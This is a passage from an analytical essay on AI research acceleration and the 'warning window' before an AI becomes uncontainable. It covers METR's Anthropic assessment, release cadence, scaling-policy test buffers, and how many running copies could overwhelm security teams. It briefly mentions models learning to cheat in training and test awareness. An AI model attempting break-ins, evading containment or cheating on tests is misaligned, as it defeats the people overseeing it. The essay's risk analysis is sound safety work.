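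Tadepalli argues that progress depends on the smaller of two returns, one to efficiency and one to capability. AI has to become more efficient so that the same chips do more research, and more capable so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold back the research, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks. Running more copies of a weak model doesn't make up for its lack of capability, just as no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

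The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Under the simple formula above, the efficiency interval means each doubling could take from two-thirds to more than twice as long as the last. Progress became self-accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This happened in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

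These estimates leave out what may be the main brake, which is scarce computing power for experiments. A lab with ten times as many ideas can't test them all if it has the same number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes this brake:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}.$$

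With computing power fixed, doubling the labour makes software progress only 46% faster, and doubling the progress takes about 3.5 times the labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the loop inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

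Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is the team's judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted about equally well.

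When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The lower figure may be more useful for estimating the warning window, because the window closes when any developer reaches the closing level. A company that speeds up while catching up with its rivals therefore shortens the window less than its own trend suggests.

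METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The 80% figure is a well-informed guess, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from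 Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### A jump or a steeper trend

Part of the apparent acceleration may have been a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at that point and found that a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fitted the later models well. Starting the steeper trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the current pace is about double the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

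A jump with no change in slope is harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support that explanation, but that the unreleased models don't fit it.

A jump and a steeper trend affect the window differently. Suppose 24 months would have remained at the old pace. If the pace has doubled, 12 months remain. If the jump is already over and the new trend is 1.63 times as steep, almost 15 months remain. A further jump during the window would shrink the gap by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper trend shortens every remaining doubling.

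The steeper trend may also have a cause other than automated research. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by separating the benchmark trends by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether the same training method simply produced gains later at Anthropic. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

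If Anthropic sped up because of a late gain from reasoning training, its trend should stay roughly straight in 2027, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it even steeper. METR saw evidence it couldn't publish that AI contributed to the speed-up. That evidence deserves some weight, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Even if AI did make the researchers more productive, it may not deserve 80% of the credit. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic would then have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and counting that increase brings AI's share below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend much more on experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. This affects the forecast because a feedback loop that needs more chips each cycle is easier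 to slow down than one that runs on software alone.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. AI capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and better research labour directly improves only the algorithms. If algorithms previously supplied half of the progress and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

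Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to grow by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic needs a growing speed-up just to keep progress at twice the old pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up reaches about tenfold after several months. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, arguing that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

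In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar number, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a July note, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed the code was as good and as concise as before and applied several economic models, which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

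These estimates bear on Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which is double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Anthropic must also be able to plausibly attribute the increase to AI doing research. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

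In its early November filing for a share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Her reading depends partly on how strictly one interprets the requirement that the speedup be due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate, so a threshold that counted only AI's contribution would not yet have been met.

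In response to METR's report, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said many of the report's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Later that month, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold.

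### What could stop the loop

In his response to METR's report, Davidson considered what it implied about each stage of the loop. He became much more confident that better models produce more research labour, because Anthropic's models had made only about two years' worth of ordinary progress in a year and he would not have expected that to increase labour so much.

Davidson changed his mind less about whether labour can produce progress without a matching increase in computing power. A doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But a shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them just by thinking harder. In the version dated 12 November, Davidson said the evidence ruled out strong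 bottleneck views. By 18 November he said only that it ruled against the most extreme ones.

Davidson made a small update on the last stage, from research effort to better models, because some recent progress seemed to come from improvements getting easier. People who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour should make a larger update on this stage, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. Tadepalli's argument about R&D compute is a version of that exception. Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether acceleration will become self-sustaining, but even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

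A developer short of computing power can get more from it by choosing better experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. In the fastest takeoffs that the AI Futures Project simulated, improvements in research taste were usually enough by themselves to make each doubling take less time than the last.

In Greenblatt's formula, getting twice as much from the same chips by choosing better experiments would raise software progress by about 37%. A chip shortage therefore looks less like a fixed limit if AI keeps getting better at deciding how to use the chips.

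### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project built the most elaborate public model of this process. It begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Coding then matters less and less as a shortage of computing power for experiments increasingly limits progress, so the next milestone depends on research taste. That milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human research staff obsolete. A later milestone is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

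With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. In some simulations, the acceleration fades until developers get more computing power.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. The project's August forecast changed little.

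After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, an AI-driven pace of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. They responded in part by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in those was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of the speed-ups employees report gave mid-2028. The February date deserves some caution because it comes from a small, unusual fraction of the simulations, and the model's previous forecast had just proved badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

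The evidence is uneven when compared with the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. But by November, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

### The parameter that moves the forecast by 21 years

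One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can change the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. It resembles the shrink ratio but applies to the increase in effective compute that each doubling needs rather than to calendar time.

Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks with 80% success, and an automated coder needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. That is 11 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the automated coder arrives after 44 months when every doubling is equally hard. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, it arrives after 27 months, and if each is 10% harder, after 74. A 10% disagreement about the difficulty of each doubling compounds,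 so it shifts the forecast by more than a year in either direction.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons. They also doubt that any finite horizon necessarily corresponds to an automated coder. In August they therefore added two other ways of setting the target, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

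Thomas Kwa of METR removed the time horizon altogether. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets out Kwa's model, from February 2026, which has eight parameters. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and research labour becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and it never reaches 100%. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and the median simulation still reached 99% in 2032. The date depends mostly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much more effective compute each further step of automation takes.

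Cotra's estimate suggests that the model was too conservative. A tenfold speed-up corresponds to 90% automation. The model would take about 15 months to reach that level at its initial growth rates, if automation started at 50%, the top of Kwa's range, in January 2026 and the model used its fastest setting for automation. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached 90% in about ten months.

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model produce dates, while Tadepalli's paper on efficiency and capability estimates whether acceleration can sustain itself once the supply of chips and researchers stops growing. The most important unknown in Tadepalli's paper is the rate of efficiency progress. METR's report does little to settle whether acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

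### Are the doublings really getting shorter?

Growth can speed up without becoming superexponential. If a doubling time falls from seven months to four and stays there, progress is exponential before and after the change. The acceleration Epoch AI found after reasoning models arrived fits this pattern, with a jump followed by a steeper straight line.

dprkay points out that a straight line on the AECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a series of such changes, each making the line steeper, could still add up to superexponential growth. But developers respond to benchmarks and benchmark designers respond to models, which might make the scores look straighter than the underlying progress.

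Combined figures for several developers can also show an acceleration that no single developer experienced. Todd gives revenue as an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Once Anthropic accounts for most of the revenue, growth can accelerate further only if an individual company's growth speeds up.

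METR's time horizon data provide little evidence that the doubling time has recently halved. The November estimate of the doubling time is no shorter than the one METR published in January for models released since 2024. The change of tasks makes that comparison unreliable, but if the pace had doubled across the whole industry, it should have been easy to see. Overall, there is strong evidence that the trend is faster than in 2023, but the evidence that each doubling is now shorter than the last comes mainly from one company over one year.

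### When the pace itself is the warning

Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's response, has proposed treating a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. A tripling would be dangerous, because new capabilities might then arrive faster than developers could adapt their safety methods. The time between doubling and tripling is not the same as the warning window, since it does not begin with a misaligned act and may not end with an uncontainable AI. But it shows how little time people might have if they waited for clear evidence of acceleration.

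The window's length depends on how the pace of progress grows. In one version of their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that the AI-driven pace was 1.2 times the historical rate in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The table extends that rise in different ways. In the last row, the pace grows by a fixed percentage with each unit of progress, as it would in a strong feedback loop. The right-hand column starts from November and applies the same growth to the 23-month window between time horizons of two hours and one working month.

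| How the pace grows | Time from double to triple | Progress in that time, at the historical rate | 23-month window becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount each month | 12 months | 30 months | 16 months |
| By a fixed percentage each month | 7 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| By a fixed percentage per unit of progress | 4 months | 10 months | 11 months |

In the last row, the pace becomes infinite about 14 months after November 2026. That is impossible, so a shortage of computing power or something else would have to limit the pace before then. The row may still describe the first few months reasonably well.

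Forethought's warning sign has already appeared, by METR's central estimate, if it counts every cause of faster progress. If it counts only AI's contribution, the pace would double two to four months after November. A six-month response would just fit between the double and triple pace in the middle row, but would finish two months late in the last row. Measuring the pace also takes time. METR's assessment took 12 weeks from its first day at Anthropic to publication, which is most of a four-month interval.

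## How many model releases fit inside the window?

The window formulas treat capability as a smooth curve, but people learn about misalignment from particular models. A developer trains a model, tests it, watches how it behaves in use, and applies what it has learned to the next one. The window is therefore also a number of generations. If it lasts $W$ months and a new model comes out every $R$ months, it contains about

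$$N = \frac{W}{R}$$

releases. A 23-month window with a release every 2.5 months holds about nine. The 45-month window in the earlier table would hold 18, and the 14-month one, in which each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, would hold five or six. In that shortest window the models also get further apart. The first 2.5 months cover about 0.7 doublings and the last 2.5 months cover about two, so the biggest steps come just before the window closes.

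### How often developers release models

The dates of Anthropic's Opus 4 models come from Jankowski (2025), in *Anthropic ships every two weeks now. Your eval window just got eaten*. The dates of its later models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures Kaplan published in December. Most of the other dates come from Epoch AI and METR. METR logs the day it added each model to its chart, which is sometimes weeks after the release.

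| Developer | Models | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, o3, GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | about 4 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, six models | August 2025 to about May 2026 | under 2 months |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | August 2025 to April 2026 | just under 3 months |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | April to September 2026 | 1.7 months |
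| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | March 2025 to April 2026 | about 6 months |

At 1.7 months per release, a 23-month window would hold 13 or 14 models instead of nine. The extra models would help only so much, because researchers would still have 23 months in total and so less time to study each one. Releases also bunch together. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released leading models, which gave researchers three systems to examine in roughly the time they would normally have for one.

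METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and two weeks is almost a fifth of a 2.5-month interval. Publishing the result can take much longer. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart 25 days after the model's release. It added GPT-5.2, released in December, on 4 February, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. METR also skips some models, and its May list of models without a time horizon included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders therefore get careful measurements of fewer generations than the release dates suggest, sometimes after the next model is already out.

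### The size of one step

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, which is

$$\log_2\frac{12}{5} \approx 1.3$$

doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, 2.5 months should bring only 0.7.

Neither time horizon is precise. Taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals gives a range from a fall of 1.2 doublings to a rise of 4.6, though this exaggerates the uncertainty because errors in the shared tasks affect both models. Cotra notes that of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Todd notes that the model was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. The increase from one model to the next may therefore have been fairly ordinary.

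Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, looks like a much bigger step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, starts its projections from a horizon of 87 hours, which is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.6. METR's tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't confirm this figure. Opus 4.7 came out in the same month and stayed on the pre-Mythos trend by Anthropic's own index, so one company can evidently take a large step and a small one within weeks of each other.

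For later models, the AECI roughly indicates step size. When Epoch AI launched its public index, it found that about five points matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. The earlier comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3 gave nine points per doubling on Anthropic's version. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, so that step was probably between half a doubling and one doubling. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, which is a difference of 0.8 to 1.4 doublings.

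机器之心 lists three such internal models, from August, September and November, with scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Anthropic's staff can learn from all three, but the public may see only the last one or a successor. Holding back a release therefore doesn't lengthen the window by itself. If research continues, the next public model is a larger step up from the previous one, as may have happened when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

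Delaying a model's training, by contrast, can slow the frontier itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is more than half of a 2.5-month release interval. But Amodei also says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could easily advance the frontier while Anthropic waits.

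### When no model lands in the gap

If the capability gap is narrow, a single release may skip it, so that no model is both capable of a recognisable failure and still containable.

Suppose successive releases are $s$ doublings apart and the gap is $n$ doublings wide, with $n$ smaller than $s$. Nobody knows where the opening level lies between two releases, so treat every position as equally likely. The first model above the opening level is then anywhere from zero to $s$ doublings above it. It lands in the gap if it is less than $n$ above, which has a probability of $n/s$. The probability that no release lands there is

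$$P(\text{skip}) = 1-\frac{n}{s}.$$

If each release advances by 1.3 doublings, as from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, a gap of one doubling has a 23% chance of containing no release, and a gap of half a doubling has a 62% chance. With steps of 2.9 doublings, the chance for a one-doubling gap would rise to 66%. When the gap $n$ is at least as large as the step $s$, at least one release must land inside it. The 6.4-doubling gap from two hours to a working month would contain at least four releases with steps of 1.3 doublings, and at least two with steps of 2.9.

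Skipping the window is therefore mainly a problem if Kokotajlo was right in 2020 that the range is very narrow. Models can no longer skip it under the broader definitions of when it opens, because they have already committed misaligned acts and people have contained them. They could still skip it if it opens only with a failure that convinces most policymakers, since the gap between such a failure and an uncontainable system might be less than one release.

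Uneven steps make skipping the gap more likely, even if their average size stays the same. Suppose steps alternate between 0.5 and 2.1 doublings, which averages 1.3, and the gap is again one doubling. Only a large step can skip the gap, and it does so if the gap opens in the first 1.1 of the step's 2.1 doublings. Each pair of steps covers 2.6 doublings, so the chance that no release lands in the gap is 1.1 divided by 2.6, or 42%, compared with 23% for even steps. Small releases after a large jump like Mythos don't fill in the capability levels it skipped.

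OpenAI's loss figures show how successive models could skip a narrow range. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68–0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732, a drop of 0.029. Two more drops of that size would take OpenAI to 0.703 and then 0.674, missing the range entirely. Real drops won't be so regular, but the range is only about 0.02 wide, which is smaller than the latest drop.

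Pachocki's proposed limits could deal with this by making developers stop at a chosen point instead of relying on luck to reach it. Developers would have to aim short of the limit, since a training run can overshoot. The limits would also need a common scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss per piece, so the same loss would mean different things at the two companies.

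### Safety buffers

In the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic noted that a company might accidentally overshoot a dangerous threshold because models come in discrete sizes and thorough tests take a long time. It committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer by designing tests that a model would pass with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

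The 2024 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for a test every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google wanted its warning tests to trigger while a model was still at least that far from a critical capability level.

A fourfold increase in effective compute is two doublings, and a sixfold increase is about 2.6. Converting these doublings into months requires a growth rate. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an example of ordinary progress, and 81-fold growth a year as an example of progress at twice that speed.

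| Increase in effective compute | Doublings | Time at 9-fold a year | Time at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The buffer has to cover the wait until the next test. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the warning level at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next. Under Anthropic's scheme, a further 1.5-fold increase would take it to the threshold. That increase is 0.6 doublings, which would take 2.2 months at the slower rate and 1.1 months at the faster one. Google's spacing and minimum buffer were equal, so in the worst case no buffer would remain unless its tests gave warning earlier than required. The three-month rules reduce this risk because they would normally require a test well before effective compute had grown fourfold.

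The schemes were hard to follow precisely. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also said that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It judged the risk minimal in both cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and required full testing once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. At the November 2026 rate, six months covers 1.7 doublings of the time horizon and two or three releases.

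Tracking effective compute can also miss a real gain in capability. The 2023 policy suggested tracking it through a measure such as loss on a test set. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Loss alone would have given no reason for a new test, though the calendar rule would still have required one.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required reports on the risks of its models. The July version calls for one every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic has released a new model, so a 23-month window would contain three to seven reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment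 or automated research. These triggers can capture improvements that would not show up in loss, but they depend on the company's own judgement. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after it starts using the model.

Google DeepMind (2025) kept its early-warning tests when it revised its framework that September. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, it can run the tests more often or set the alert to trigger earlier. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels". Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The lower threshold widens the range of capability that triggers a response, so a new model is less likely to skip past it.

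### Several releases can share one base model

Even nine releases inside the window might not provide nine separate chances to learn. Developers can release several products from one base model (a model that has only been through pretraining) by extending or changing the later training. The identical losses of the three Sonnet models suggest that they had the same base or very similar ones, though loss alone can't prove it. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also had equal losses, at 0.250, and Fable 5.1 had a loss of 0.248.

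Suppose each release has a 20% chance of revealing some serious form of misalignment. If nine releases are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is

$$1-0.8^9 \approx 87\%.$$

If the nine releases come from three base models, and releases with the same base either all reveal the problem or all fail to, the chance that at least one reveals it is only $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. The true chance is probably between this and the figure for nine independent releases, because later training can create a new problem or expose an old one. The large rise in capability between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could have allowed failures that the earlier model was too weak to produce.

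Models built on different base models can still share a flaw from later training. Kaplan published alignment-audit scores for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went through later training in the same batch. Measured misalignment was lower in the larger models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most aware that it was being tested. If a training environment they shared rewarded cheating, all four could learn to cheat, and a test based on the same mistaken assumption as that environment could miss it in all of them. Other companies' models probably share fewer flaws with these, but a developer can learn from them only if their makers disclose what went wrong.

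## How does the number of running copies change the closing date?

After a release, the developer runs many copies of the new model at once, each called an instance. The closing level in the main example, a time horizon of 167 hours, doesn't depend on the number of instances. But the number matters because only a limited number of people are trying to stop the AI. A security team that can handle ten break-in attempts a week could contain one instance that makes five, but a thousand instances making five each would overwhelm it, even though the model's benchmark scores would be the same.

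METR's time horizon excludes the effect of running more copies by design, since it covers only work that is hard to divide, unlike searching thousands of systems for one weakness, which is very easy to split among copies.

### A boundary on two axes

A better picture has ability per instance on one axis and the number of instances on the other. The closing level is then a sloping line, which a very able model crosses with a few copies and a weaker one only with many. A simple version is

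$$K(N) = K_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of instances on the day the window opens and $K_0$ is the closing level for that number. The exponent $\beta$ is the number of doublings of ability that one doubling of copies can replace. If $\beta$ is 0, extra copies add nothing. If it is 1, twice as many copies are as good as twice the time horizon.

When ability doubles every $T$ months and the number of copies every $M$ months, the window becomes

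$$W = \frac{n}{\dfrac{1}{T}+\dfrac{\beta}{M}}.$$

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, or one doubling every 5.5 months. The table combines that rate with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months and a gap to close from two hours to a working month.

| $\beta$ | Only ability grows | Only the number grows | Both grow |
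|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 months | 29 years | 22 months |
| 0.25 | 23 months | 12 years | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 23 months | 70 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 23 months | 35 months | 14 months |

Nobody has measured $\beta$ for containment. If $\beta$ is small, then steady growth in the number of copies brings the closing date forward by only a few months.

A sudden jump in the number of copies could matter more. A developer that went from a single test instance to a thousand would add ten doublings in an afternoon. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the increase would lower the closing level by 2.5 doublings, or nine months of progress, without a new model or any change in benchmark scores.

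The real boundary can't stay a straight line down to very short horizons. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a one-minute horizon would become uncontainable with about ten thousand times as many copies, which is absurd. There must be some minimum ability below which no number of copies is enough, and $\beta$ probably shrinks as the number of copies grows.

### How many instances could run

The number of instances is the computing power available for running models, $C$, divided by what one instance uses, $c$. To compare them with human workers, multiply by their speed relative to a person, $s$, and by the extra hours they work:

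$$\text{full-time workers} = \frac{C}{c}\times s\times\frac{168}{40}.$$

The last factor is the number of hours in a week divided by a 40-hour working week.

Li and Bye (2026) made the most recent estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, from 2025 through 2027. They then calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips this memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the chips could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, which would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run almost 2 billion copies of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching from Claude Fable 5 to that model would therefore add five or six doublings of copies, though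 the copies would be less capable.

The number of copies that a given set of chips can run depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in view. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (pieces of text) Nvidia's Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran one large open model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second on short requests, 6 billion with the amount of text a coding agent typically handles, and 500 million with about five times that amount. At 35 tokens a second per user, roughly the slowest speed people accept, that is enough for 570 million, 170 million and 14 million instances respectively. An AI following a long plan would probably need to keep the largest of these amounts of text in view, so the 14 million estimate may be the relevant one.

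Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It combined two methods. The first assumed that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's models were producing around 19 trillion tokens a day, which would make them equivalent to 80 million workers. The second used METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method, which divides computing power by the estimated needs of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

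That interval spans 9.6 doublings. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the uncertainty about the number of running copies corresponds to 2.4 doublings of ability, or almost nine months in the closing date.

All these figures count how much work instances could attempt, which is weak evidence of how good that work would be. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two best, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

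The number of copies a developer can run also grows much faster at a fixed level of ability than for the latest model. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At these rates, the company could run 52 times as many copies at the same level of ability each year, a doubling every 2.1 months. If a level of ability were dangerous only with a thousand times as many copies as a developer could afford today, the developer could afford them in 21 months. Cheap models can therefore cross the boundary later, even if nobody worried about their level of ability when it was new.

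### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

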